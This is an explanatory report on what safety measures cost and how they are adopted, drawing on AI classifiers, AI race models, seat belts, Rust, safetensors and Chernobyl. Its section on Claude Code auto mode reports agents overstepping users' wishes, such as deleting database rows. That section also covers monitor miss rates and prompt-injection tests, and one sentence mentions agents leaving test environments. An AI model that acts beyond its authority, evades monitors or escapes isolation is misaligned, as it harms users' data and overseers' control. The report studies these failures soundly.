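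### What safety measures cost AI developers

The cost of a safety measure includes more than its purchase price. It may delay a release, use computing power, make the product less useful or take up staff time. (When the measure is alignment, the total is the alignment tax.)

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed recent figures on the cost of a precaution. Its classifiers are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the newer one adds about 1%. These classifiers guard against misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, but a monitor that looked for signs of an accident would have similar kinds of cost.

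Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they achieved the saving. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which made it harder to evade but cost about 50% more than the old system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes on only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with newer models and software improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they used a probe for the first check. A probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The finished system cost less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier, and it was also the most robust system they tested.

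For a developer that spends $100 million a year running its models, the annual cost of this safeguard would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. If the safeguard prevented $5 million a year of the developer's own losses, the developer would skip the first version and adopt the second. Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier system's computing cost and refusals "limited the deployment viability".

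Anthropic measured these percentages on its own product. For the original estimate, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it took 1,000 exchanges from real use, counted the text each classifier would read and write, and multiplied by the prices it charges customers for models of the same size. A developer with different prices or longer conversations would get a different figure.

A safeguard that blocks harmless requests also makes the product worse. The first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and the new ones refuse 0.05%. However, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the 0.38% increase was not statistically significant, so the drop in refusals is less certain than the reduction in computing.

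When a company chooses a defence, refusals of harmless requests can matter far more than computing costs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares defences that use extra instructions or extra calls to a model. One defence makes up to four calls per request and had about 1.4 times the computing cost of an undefended model. Another was cheaper, but on one model, in tests that added a decoy image to each request, it refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests. A company that compared only computing costs would choose the second defence, which could leave it with a product that few customers would buy.

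Safeguards also slow down each answer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured a delay of 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that reuses the main model's calculations. Few people chatting with a model would notice either delay. But if an AI agent takes 10,000 steps and the safeguard checks them one at a time, a separate classifier adds 8 to 15 minutes and the probe adds about 40 seconds.

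Shah and colleagues recommend measuring such losses in conditions as close as possible to real use. For instance, a developer choosing between an AI system that reasons in a form people can read and one that doesn't should compare the safety gained and the performance lost on realistic tasks. They expect most progress to come from improving the performance of the safer design, so that developers give up less by choosing it.

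These measurements leave out staff time and delayed releases, which could easily cost more than computing. If a monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day and each takes five minutes to dismiss, the company needs about ten full-time reviewers. If a product would earn $2 million a week, a two-week safety test costs up to $4 million in lost sales, and could cost much more if a rival launches first.

### Whether companies spend safety gains on speed

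The main objection to relying on cheaper and better precautions is that companies may respond to lower risk by taking more risks. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. Critch makes a similar claim, that companies use safety advances to release products sooner.

If a safeguard halves the risk of each run, a company that doubles its number of runs cancels the benefit, and one that runs the system 2.5 times as often raises expected harm by 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). The benefit of a safeguard that cut the risk per run by 90% would be much harder to cancel, because it would take ten times as many runs to do so.

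Liability rules affect how often a company runs a risky system. Under strict liability, as Shavell shows, a company that can pay in full adds another run only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm. A negligence rule can lead a company with few assets to take a precaution, but a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore ignores the remaining harm when it decides how often to run the system, and runs it too often.

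When a safeguard becomes cheaper, a developer that had none may adopt it and lower its risk, but a developer that already paid for the expensive version becomes no safer. If that developer's extra computing cost fell from 23.7% to 1%, its total cost per request would fall by about 18%, and it might run its models more. Making a safeguard cheaper therefore helps most where few developers already have it.

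### Models of an AI race

Competition gives companies another reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

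Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

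safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to 1 or more. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every team's skill. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

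| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any team's skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. So does knowledge of rivals' progress, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A disaster is the worst outcome for the teams too, but they take risks because they also lose something if a rival wins. In the adoption rule, competition increases c by adding the chance of losing the race to the other costs of a precaution.

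Technical work can help even in this model. When μ is higher, skill matters more, skimping on safety gains a team less, and the risk is lower at every level of information. With two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the risk from 50% to 25%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest directing research towards approaches to AI in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

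The model has one prize and one possible disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. Real companies compete for years and can lose customers or a licence after an accident, as some makers of self-driving cars have. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they aren't estimates of the danger in any real race.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model of what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his co-authors built the app with the research group Modeling Cooperation. In the model, companies choose a combination of safety and performance, and higher performance brings more risk. A technical breakthrough then makes AI safer at each level of performance. A company can keep its performance the same and gain the extra safety, or it can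 pursue higher performance and give up some of that safety. Competition encourages the second choice, and companies may end up running as much risk as before the breakthrough.

A safety breakthrough can raise total risk, but only if it improves safety at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. A more realistic worry is that companies will respond in ways that offset most or all of the safety benefit.

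When higher performance is impractically expensive, companies can't trade a safety improvement for more performance, so any improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most with companies that care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as it will go. More careful companies still have room to increase performance. A small safety improvement may encourage them to do so, and only a large one is sure to leave everyone safer. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the performance limit, which would let companies at the limit trade part of the safety gain for more performance.

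*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, applies similar reasoning to subsidies. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If safety greatly reduces performance, a subsidy that helps a weaker developer catch up makes the race closer, and both developers skimp on safety. If safety reduces performance only a little, they stay safe even when they are evenly matched. A precaution that reduces performance less may therefore make it less dangerous for a government to promote competition.

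*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Unsafe development was faster but added to their own risk of losing out. The study found that falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. The models of Trager and his co-authors emphasise the danger of a close race, whereas this result suggests that a developer who is losing also needs watching. But the participants were playing a game, without the lawyers, customers and safety staff who can restrain a company.

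The models give different results on whether hiding capabilities makes a race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In their model, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance of capabilities is safest. Each result could hold in a different situation. A team in a one-time race may feel less pressure to rush if it can't see its rivals' progress, but firms that have agreed to go slowly probably need to see that the others are doing the same.

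Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low and don't race when it is high. So a safety advance could restart a race that firms had stopped for fear of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the effect of harm to others from the effect of competing for a prize. The difference matters because liability can make a company pay for harm to others, but the first company to finish still gets the prize.

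### Evidence from road safety

Researchers have argued about risk compensation on the roads for half a century. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car-safety rules had saved car occupants' lives, but had led to enough extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars to offset the gain. He thought drivers took more risks because they felt safer. An early rebuttal, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called his conclusions unwarranted and pointed to data he hadn't considered. Peltzman himself later told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that his seat-belt research was "a primitive piece of work". He added that his critics accept that people respond to safety measures this way, and that the debate is about how much.

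Seat-belt laws don't seem to make people drive much less carefully. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the American road-safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that belts make people drive less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5% to 9% fall in deaths among people in cars. Deaths among people outside cars didn't rise in the main estimates, but they did in a few alternative calculations, including some that gave more weight to states with larger populations. The studies therefore don't rule out some increase in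 careless driving.

Systems that warn drivers provide better evidence for Peltzman's idea. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) compared speeding tickets across 6,318 car models in Israel, covering about 2.6 million cars. They studied systems that warn drivers when they drift out of a lane, get too close to the car in front, or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. Their estimates imply that models with one of these systems had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for distance driven and type of car.

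Vertlib and colleagues used parking tickets as a sign of readiness to break traffic rules. When they accounted for these tickets, the link between warning systems and speeding held only for drivers prone to violations. The warnings may not have caused the speeding, since people who choose cars with these systems may differ in other ways. The study also counted tickets rather than injuries. Vertlib and colleagues cite a simulation in which drivers' choices reduced the effectiveness of such systems by up to about half compared with earlier estimates, but the systems still prevented an estimated 13% to 30% of crashes.

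On the roads, compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it, and some drivers compensate much more than others. AI companies may compensate more than drivers. A driver who speeds risks his own life and usually saves only a few minutes, but an AI company may bear only a small share of the harm and gain a whole market. Modeling Cooperation likewise expects competition to make compensation worse in AI than it is with seat belts or bicycle helmets. But a company needs customers, staff and computing power before it can expand, while a driver can speed up at any moment.

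A company can record how often its systems run and how often a run fails, before and after it adopts a safeguard, to check whether increased use is offsetting the safeguard's benefit. If failures per run fall by half but the number of runs more than doubles, the company has more failures in total than before.

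## How safe defaults work and where they fail

Safe defaults in software have the same advantage and weakness as a guard on a power saw. Suppose a worker makes 200 cuts a day and obeys the warning sign beside the saw 99.9% of the time. The chance of no lapse is about 82% over a day (0.999^200) and about 37% over a five-day week. A guard over the blade replaces those thousand weekly decisions with a few, but if someone takes it off, every cut is dangerous until somebody puts it back.

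### The hierarchy of controls

Specialists in workplace safety rank precautions in a hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels in order of general effectiveness. The examples below illustrate these levels.

| Level | In a workshop | With an AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy the parts ready-cut | Give the agent no connection to the company's live database |
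| Substitution | Use a less dangerous tool | Let the agent work on a copy of the database |
| Engineering controls | Fit a guard over the blade | Install software that blocks destructive commands |
| Administrative controls | Tell workers to keep their hands clear | Ask a person to approve each command |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear a face shield | Keep a backup, so that the user can restore lost data |

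Elimination and substitution leave a tired worker with less danger to avoid. An engineering control keeps people away from a danger that is still there. Protective equipment, like a procedure, depends on people using it properly every time. The comparison with software is weakest in the bottom row, since an automatic backup needs much less attention than a face shield.

The upper levels aren't always available. According to an older version of NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* page, elimination and substitution tend to be the hardest to introduce into an existing process, although they may be cheap and simple while the process is still being designed. OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, advises employers in *Hazard Prevention and Control* to choose controls that are feasible, effective and permanent.

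The reasoning behind the ranking is stronger than the statistical evidence for it. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found too much variation between studies to combine the results for every type of intervention. The findings for most types came from limited sources, and the reviewers couldn't check whether researchers had tended to publish only their successes. Cases where people tried two levels of control against the same danger, as they have with AI agents and seat belts, are more informative.

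Software developers have also moved several well-known precautions up the hierarchy. In the three cases below, the main danger is attackers, so most of the harm would be misuse. The cases still help explain accidents, because in each one specialists already knew the precaution and many people weren't taking it.

### Free certificates and encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a file confirming that the site's operator controls its web address. Let's Encrypt (2025), a service that issues certificates, said in a conference talk that before 2015 the process of getting one was mostly manual and complex, that it was often expensive, and that many site owners weren't convinced they needed encryption.

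Let's Encrypt launched in December 2015 and made certificates free. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs the service with money from sponsors and donors. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the address and renews the certificate before it expires. Certificates last only 90 days, which encourages operators to automate renewal. In the adoption rule, the site owner's cost c fell almost to zero, so even owners who saw little benefit in encryption had a reason to adopt it.

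The measured growth in web encryption depends on which figures one compares. In its annual report, ISRG (2025) compares a global figure, 39% of page loads when the service started, with a regional one, over 95% today "in many parts of the world". The software developer Willison (2025) uses the encrypted share of Firefox traffic for both dates and reports a rise from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80%. In an anniversary post, ISRG says the share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then stopped rising.

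The number of websites using the service kept growing, from 492 million to 762 million in one year, while the global share of encrypted connections stayed about level. Certificate counts are therefore a poor measure of how much safer browsing has become. ISRG prefers to judge its work by the share of encrypted connections, and it doesn't claim all the credit for the increase.

About a fifth of connections remain unencrypted. Encryption also doesn't show that a website is legitimate, since a fraudster can get a certificate for a fake bank as easily as a real business can get one for its own site. Dechonet's personal blog post *Let's Encrypt Changed the Internet (for Better and Worse)* argues that the old price deterred some fraudsters, because few would pay $150 for a certificate for a fake page they meant to use for three days. The post doesn't measure how much fraud the price prevented.

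### Memory-safe languages in Android

A programming mistake in C or C++ can let a program read or write memory that it should never touch. Attackers use such mistakes to take over devices. Google's documentation for Android, its phone operating system, describes them as consistently the largest source of security flaws since the first release. For years Google relied on careful programming, tools that search for mistakes, and patches for flaws found later.

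In 2019 Google began to focus on writing new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. It chose Rust for low-level parts of Android. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a device can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory. Google didn't rewrite all its old code, partly because old code has fewer flaws as it ages.

The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory mistakes fell from 76% to 24% over six years. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common. Vander Stoep's (2025) *Rust in Android*, an article on Google's security blog, reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025.

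Google paid for the switch to Rust, including training its programmers, but also gained from it. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of Google's programmers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Teams may have picked easier projects for Rust, which would explain some of the difference. But if the savings are real, c in the adoption rule is negative, and a company would switch even if it bore none of the harm from security flaws.

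Google has found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and it found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even if there were ten more undiscovered flaws, the rate would still be over 400 times lower than for C and C++.

Much of the danger remains in C and C++ code, which Google is still adding to Android, though more slowly than before. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't fully check. The one potential flaw was in such a section. A second safeguard, a memory manager called Scudo, places guard areas around blocks of memory, which would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw. Many Android devices use Scudo by default, but in late 2025 Google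 was still working with other companies to make it mandatory.

### Safer loading of AI model files

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. For years developers usually shared these weights in pickle files, a format from the programming language Python that can also contain code. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, saves models in this format. When someone opens a pickle file in the ordinary way, the computer may run any code it contains. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with a model file whose added code would delete all the files on the user's machine.

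The traditional precautions were to open only files from trusted people and to scan the rest. But *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that scanners handle only some formats and miss some unsafe files.

Developers have since changed both the files and the software that opens them. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, introduced safetensors, a format that can hold the numbers but not code. This eliminates the hazard for anyone who uses only that format. In January 2025, PyTorch's developers changed how their library opens the older files. By default, it now loads only weights and a limited set of simple data, though users can override this. The developers of the two tools did the design work, but model publishers had to convert their files, and some users had to change programs that no longer ran.

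Safer model formats have been adopted much less completely than web encryption. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked models on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that pickle files were still common and their monthly downloads were rising. Collections that offered only safer formats had far fewer downloads. These figures probably overstate the exposure, because a collection that offers both formats counts as containing pickle, and many of its users may open only the safe file. Still, *PickleBall* predicts that pickle files will remain a risk for several years.

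A website owner can install a certificate without waiting for anyone else, since browsers already support it, but a model publisher who drops the old format risks losing every user whose software still depends on it. A change that requires many people to act together is likely to take longer, even when each person has to make little effort.

### AI agents that ask for approval

An AI coding agent writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away.

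Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. These high rates don't prove that users weren't paying attention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands.

To measure attention to approval requests directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people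 stop reading requests after approving a long series of harmless ones.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and let through 6 that testers had stopped.

This is an unusually direct comparison between an administrative control and an engineering control, although it comes from the company that sells the product. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were working in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would catch only about 41% of them.

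People seem to review more carefully when an agent asks them about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of the gap must come from differences of taste about plans. Even so, asking a person to judge one plan may use their attention better than asking about each of the hundred commands that carry it out.

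Auto mode restricts the agent without asking the user to approve every step. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. The checking model examines other actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand groups of programs, which would have interrupted training on hundreds of processors.

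Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and stopped charging those customers for the extra computing. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

The published results come from before the August change, while people still had to choose auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use.

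Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes. If harm per change fell by about 60%, as harm per flagged session did, the additional changes would offset only a small part of that reduction.

Outside tests give mixed evidence of how much the check helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to trick the agent with hidden instructions in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the check had almost nothing to stop in that test, because even without it the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

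### Defaults that people switch off

A default that takes effort to work with gives people a reason to get rid of it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, many of these rules were broad enough to allow effectively any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off altogether.

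A milder default can therefore protect more people than a strict one. Suppose a strict setting stops 95% of dangerous actions while it is on, but 40% of users turn it off, so it stops 57% overall. A milder setting that stops 85% while it is on, and that only 5% of users turn off, stops about 81% overall. A developer who measures only how well each setting works while it is on will wrongly choose the strict one.

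Auto mode addresses some of this. While it is on, it ignores the broadest rules that users wrote earlier. It also never approves certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to do it personally or leave auto mode. A company's administrators can choose the setting for all staff, so one office makes the decision instead of many hurried programmers. But administrators can also disable auto mode for everyone, so the organisation still has to make one good decision.

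### Systems that keep the old setting

A new default usually applies only to new files, code or sessions. If people replace a tenth of their installations each year, 59% of the original installations will still have the old setting after five years. Claude Code users who had already set their own default kept it when Anthropic changed the standard one, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Large business customers also kept the old default at first, so their administrators could review the change.

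Safe defaults can leave old code and files in place, and how much this matters depends on where the danger lies. Google could leave much of Android's old code alone and still reduce the number of flaws quickly, because the flaws were concentrated in new code. But a malicious model file in the pickle format doesn't become less dangerous with age, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for people with older software. To remove that risk, someone has to find and delete the old files or change the software so that it won't open them.

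Changing the default also does not protect a system that nobody isolated, as in some of the 2026 cases where AI agents left their test environments.

### Safe settings that block useful work

Sometimes people reject the safe setting because it won't let them do their jobs. Safetensors can't store a model's structure or the current state of its training, so a developer who wants to pause training and resume it later has to save that information another way. The *Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* concludes that developers need new formats and ways to reduce the danger when they can't avoid an unsafe one. Android's programmers have a similar problem because an operating system has to communicate directly with hardware. Vander Stoep says a simple ban on unsafe code wouldn't work.

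The strongest protection for AI agents is isolation, which keeps the agent away from anything it could damage. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and a task that needs the internet or the user's own computer breaks the isolation. A programmer who wants the agent to install an update or publish a website will run into these limits almost immediately.

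A check that blocks only some actions is less disruptive, but its designers have to balance the risk of blocking harmless actions against the risk of allowing harmful ones. Anthropic's check has two stages. The first is a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful, and the second reasons more carefully about the blocked actions and releases those that seem harmless. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

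| Design | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would cause 850 unnecessary interruptions and the full system would cause 40. But the full system lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the filter alone. Because there were only 52 dangerous actions in the test, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

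Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

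### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s, most Americans didn't wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but carmakers said they needed more time. As a temporary measure, the agency turned to the ignition interlock, a device meant to keep a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. From August 1973, carmakers fitted it to almost all new cars.

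NHTSA had done little research on how drivers would react. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) identified only one earlier study the agency had funded, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half of trips in cars with a buzzer and a light, and on 56% of trips in cars that also had the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock wasn't statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

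The interlock did better on the road than in that trial. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer and light. A survey of 19 cities found belt use of about 67% in 1974 cars, again compared with 28%. But the gains shrank as owners disconnected the interlock. Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who opposed the device and said she had bypassed hers, cited a finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 cars had done so.

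General Motors, Chrysler and two other companies had asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they doubted its reliability, according to a history published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). NHTSA replied that their concerns were speculative and that quality control was the companies' responsibility. By 19 October 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% of them opposed the device. The press published stories of interlocks that malfunctioned, and opponents in the House of Representatives spoke of stranded motorists and individual liberty.

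The House voted 339 to 49 in August 1974 to forbid the requirement, and the Senate voted 64 to 21 against it the following month. The final law, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974), barred federal safety standards from requiring an interlock or a buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Ford still urged all Americans to wear seat belts.

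NHTSA then required a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Congress had in effect replaced a device that roughly doubled belt use with one that made no measurable difference. According to IIHS's history, the reaction to the interlock also overshadowed attempts over the next ten years to require airbags.

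The public hadn't turned against engineering controls in general. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that forced people to change their behaviour, whether by technology or by law. Drivers don't have to do anything to use an airbag, but the interlock made them fasten their seat belts every time they started the car, and it could leave even a careful driver stranded when it failed. Longer trials in people's own cars might have revealed both problems while NHTSA could still change the design.

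Belt use eventually rose after states began to pass laws requiring belts in the mid-1980s and police later enforced them in well-publicised campaigns. The Transportation Research Board credits these laws and their enforcement with most of the increase to 75% by 2002, though belts had also become more comfortable. Laws and fines are administrative controls, which the hierarchy ranks below an interlock, but they lasted longer than the belt interlock did. Enforcement mattered too, since belt use in 2002 was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the others. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports 91.3% use nationally among adults in front seats.

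## What Chernobyl and the 2018 Uber crash show about causes

Steven Byrnes blames Chernobyl on people not following best practice, and in 1986 the first international report on the accident took much the same view. In 1992, the group that wrote it withdrew several of its charges against the operators and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

### The first report on Chernobyl

The accident at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine happened during a test of a safety measure. If the station lost its electricity supply, its diesel generators would need a short time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could supply power during that time as it slowed down. They ran the test on 26 April 1986, during a scheduled shutdown of the fourth reactor. The reactor's power surged out of control, destroying the core and part of the building.

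Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then spent a week writing the *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. INSAG mentioned that the test plan was unsafe and the reactor was unstable at low power. But it stressed that the operators had broken basic rules, deliberately withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems.

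This was close to the official Soviet position. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet scientist Valeriy Legasov argued in Vienna that only flagrant violations could have turned the design's weaknesses into a disaster. INSAG had no evidence to check whether the operators' rules suited the reactor. It warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

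### What INSAG changed in 1992

Two Soviet committees later re-examined the accident, and analysts in other countries modelled it again. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, used their results to review INSAG's earlier charges.

| What INSAG criticised in 1986 | What INSAG concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, against the rules. | No rule forbade this, though one should have. |
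| They disconnected the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident. Running the reactor for about 11 hours without this system still showed a poor attitude to safety. |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Normal procedures required them to block it at low power. The shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. |
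| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. | They did not reset one of its two levels, but the other worked throughout. |
| They ran all eight main coolant pumps at once. | No document forbade this, though the flow through some pumps seems to have exceeded the limits. |
| They left too few control rods in the core. | They did break this rule, but probably did not know how few rods remained. |

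INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, and when the operators couldn't reach that level, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. INSAG considered this their worst decision, because the operators knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one the plan assumed.

INSAG mainly revised its account of the reactor. In this design, called the RBMK, the cooling water also absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer of them, so the reaction can speed up, which makes more heat and more steam. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not in the state the reactor had reached that night.

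The control rods had a flaw too. Operators lower these rods into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most of the RBMK's rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

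Chernobyl's control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and almost all of them were at the top when an operator started the emergency shutdown. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group thought the shutdown probably contributed decisively to the explosion, though it accepted that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

The operators also couldn't easily see the danger. They had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the computer that calculated this figure was about 50 metres from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes. They believed the limit was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core, and didn't know that withdrawing rods also made the effect of steam much stronger.

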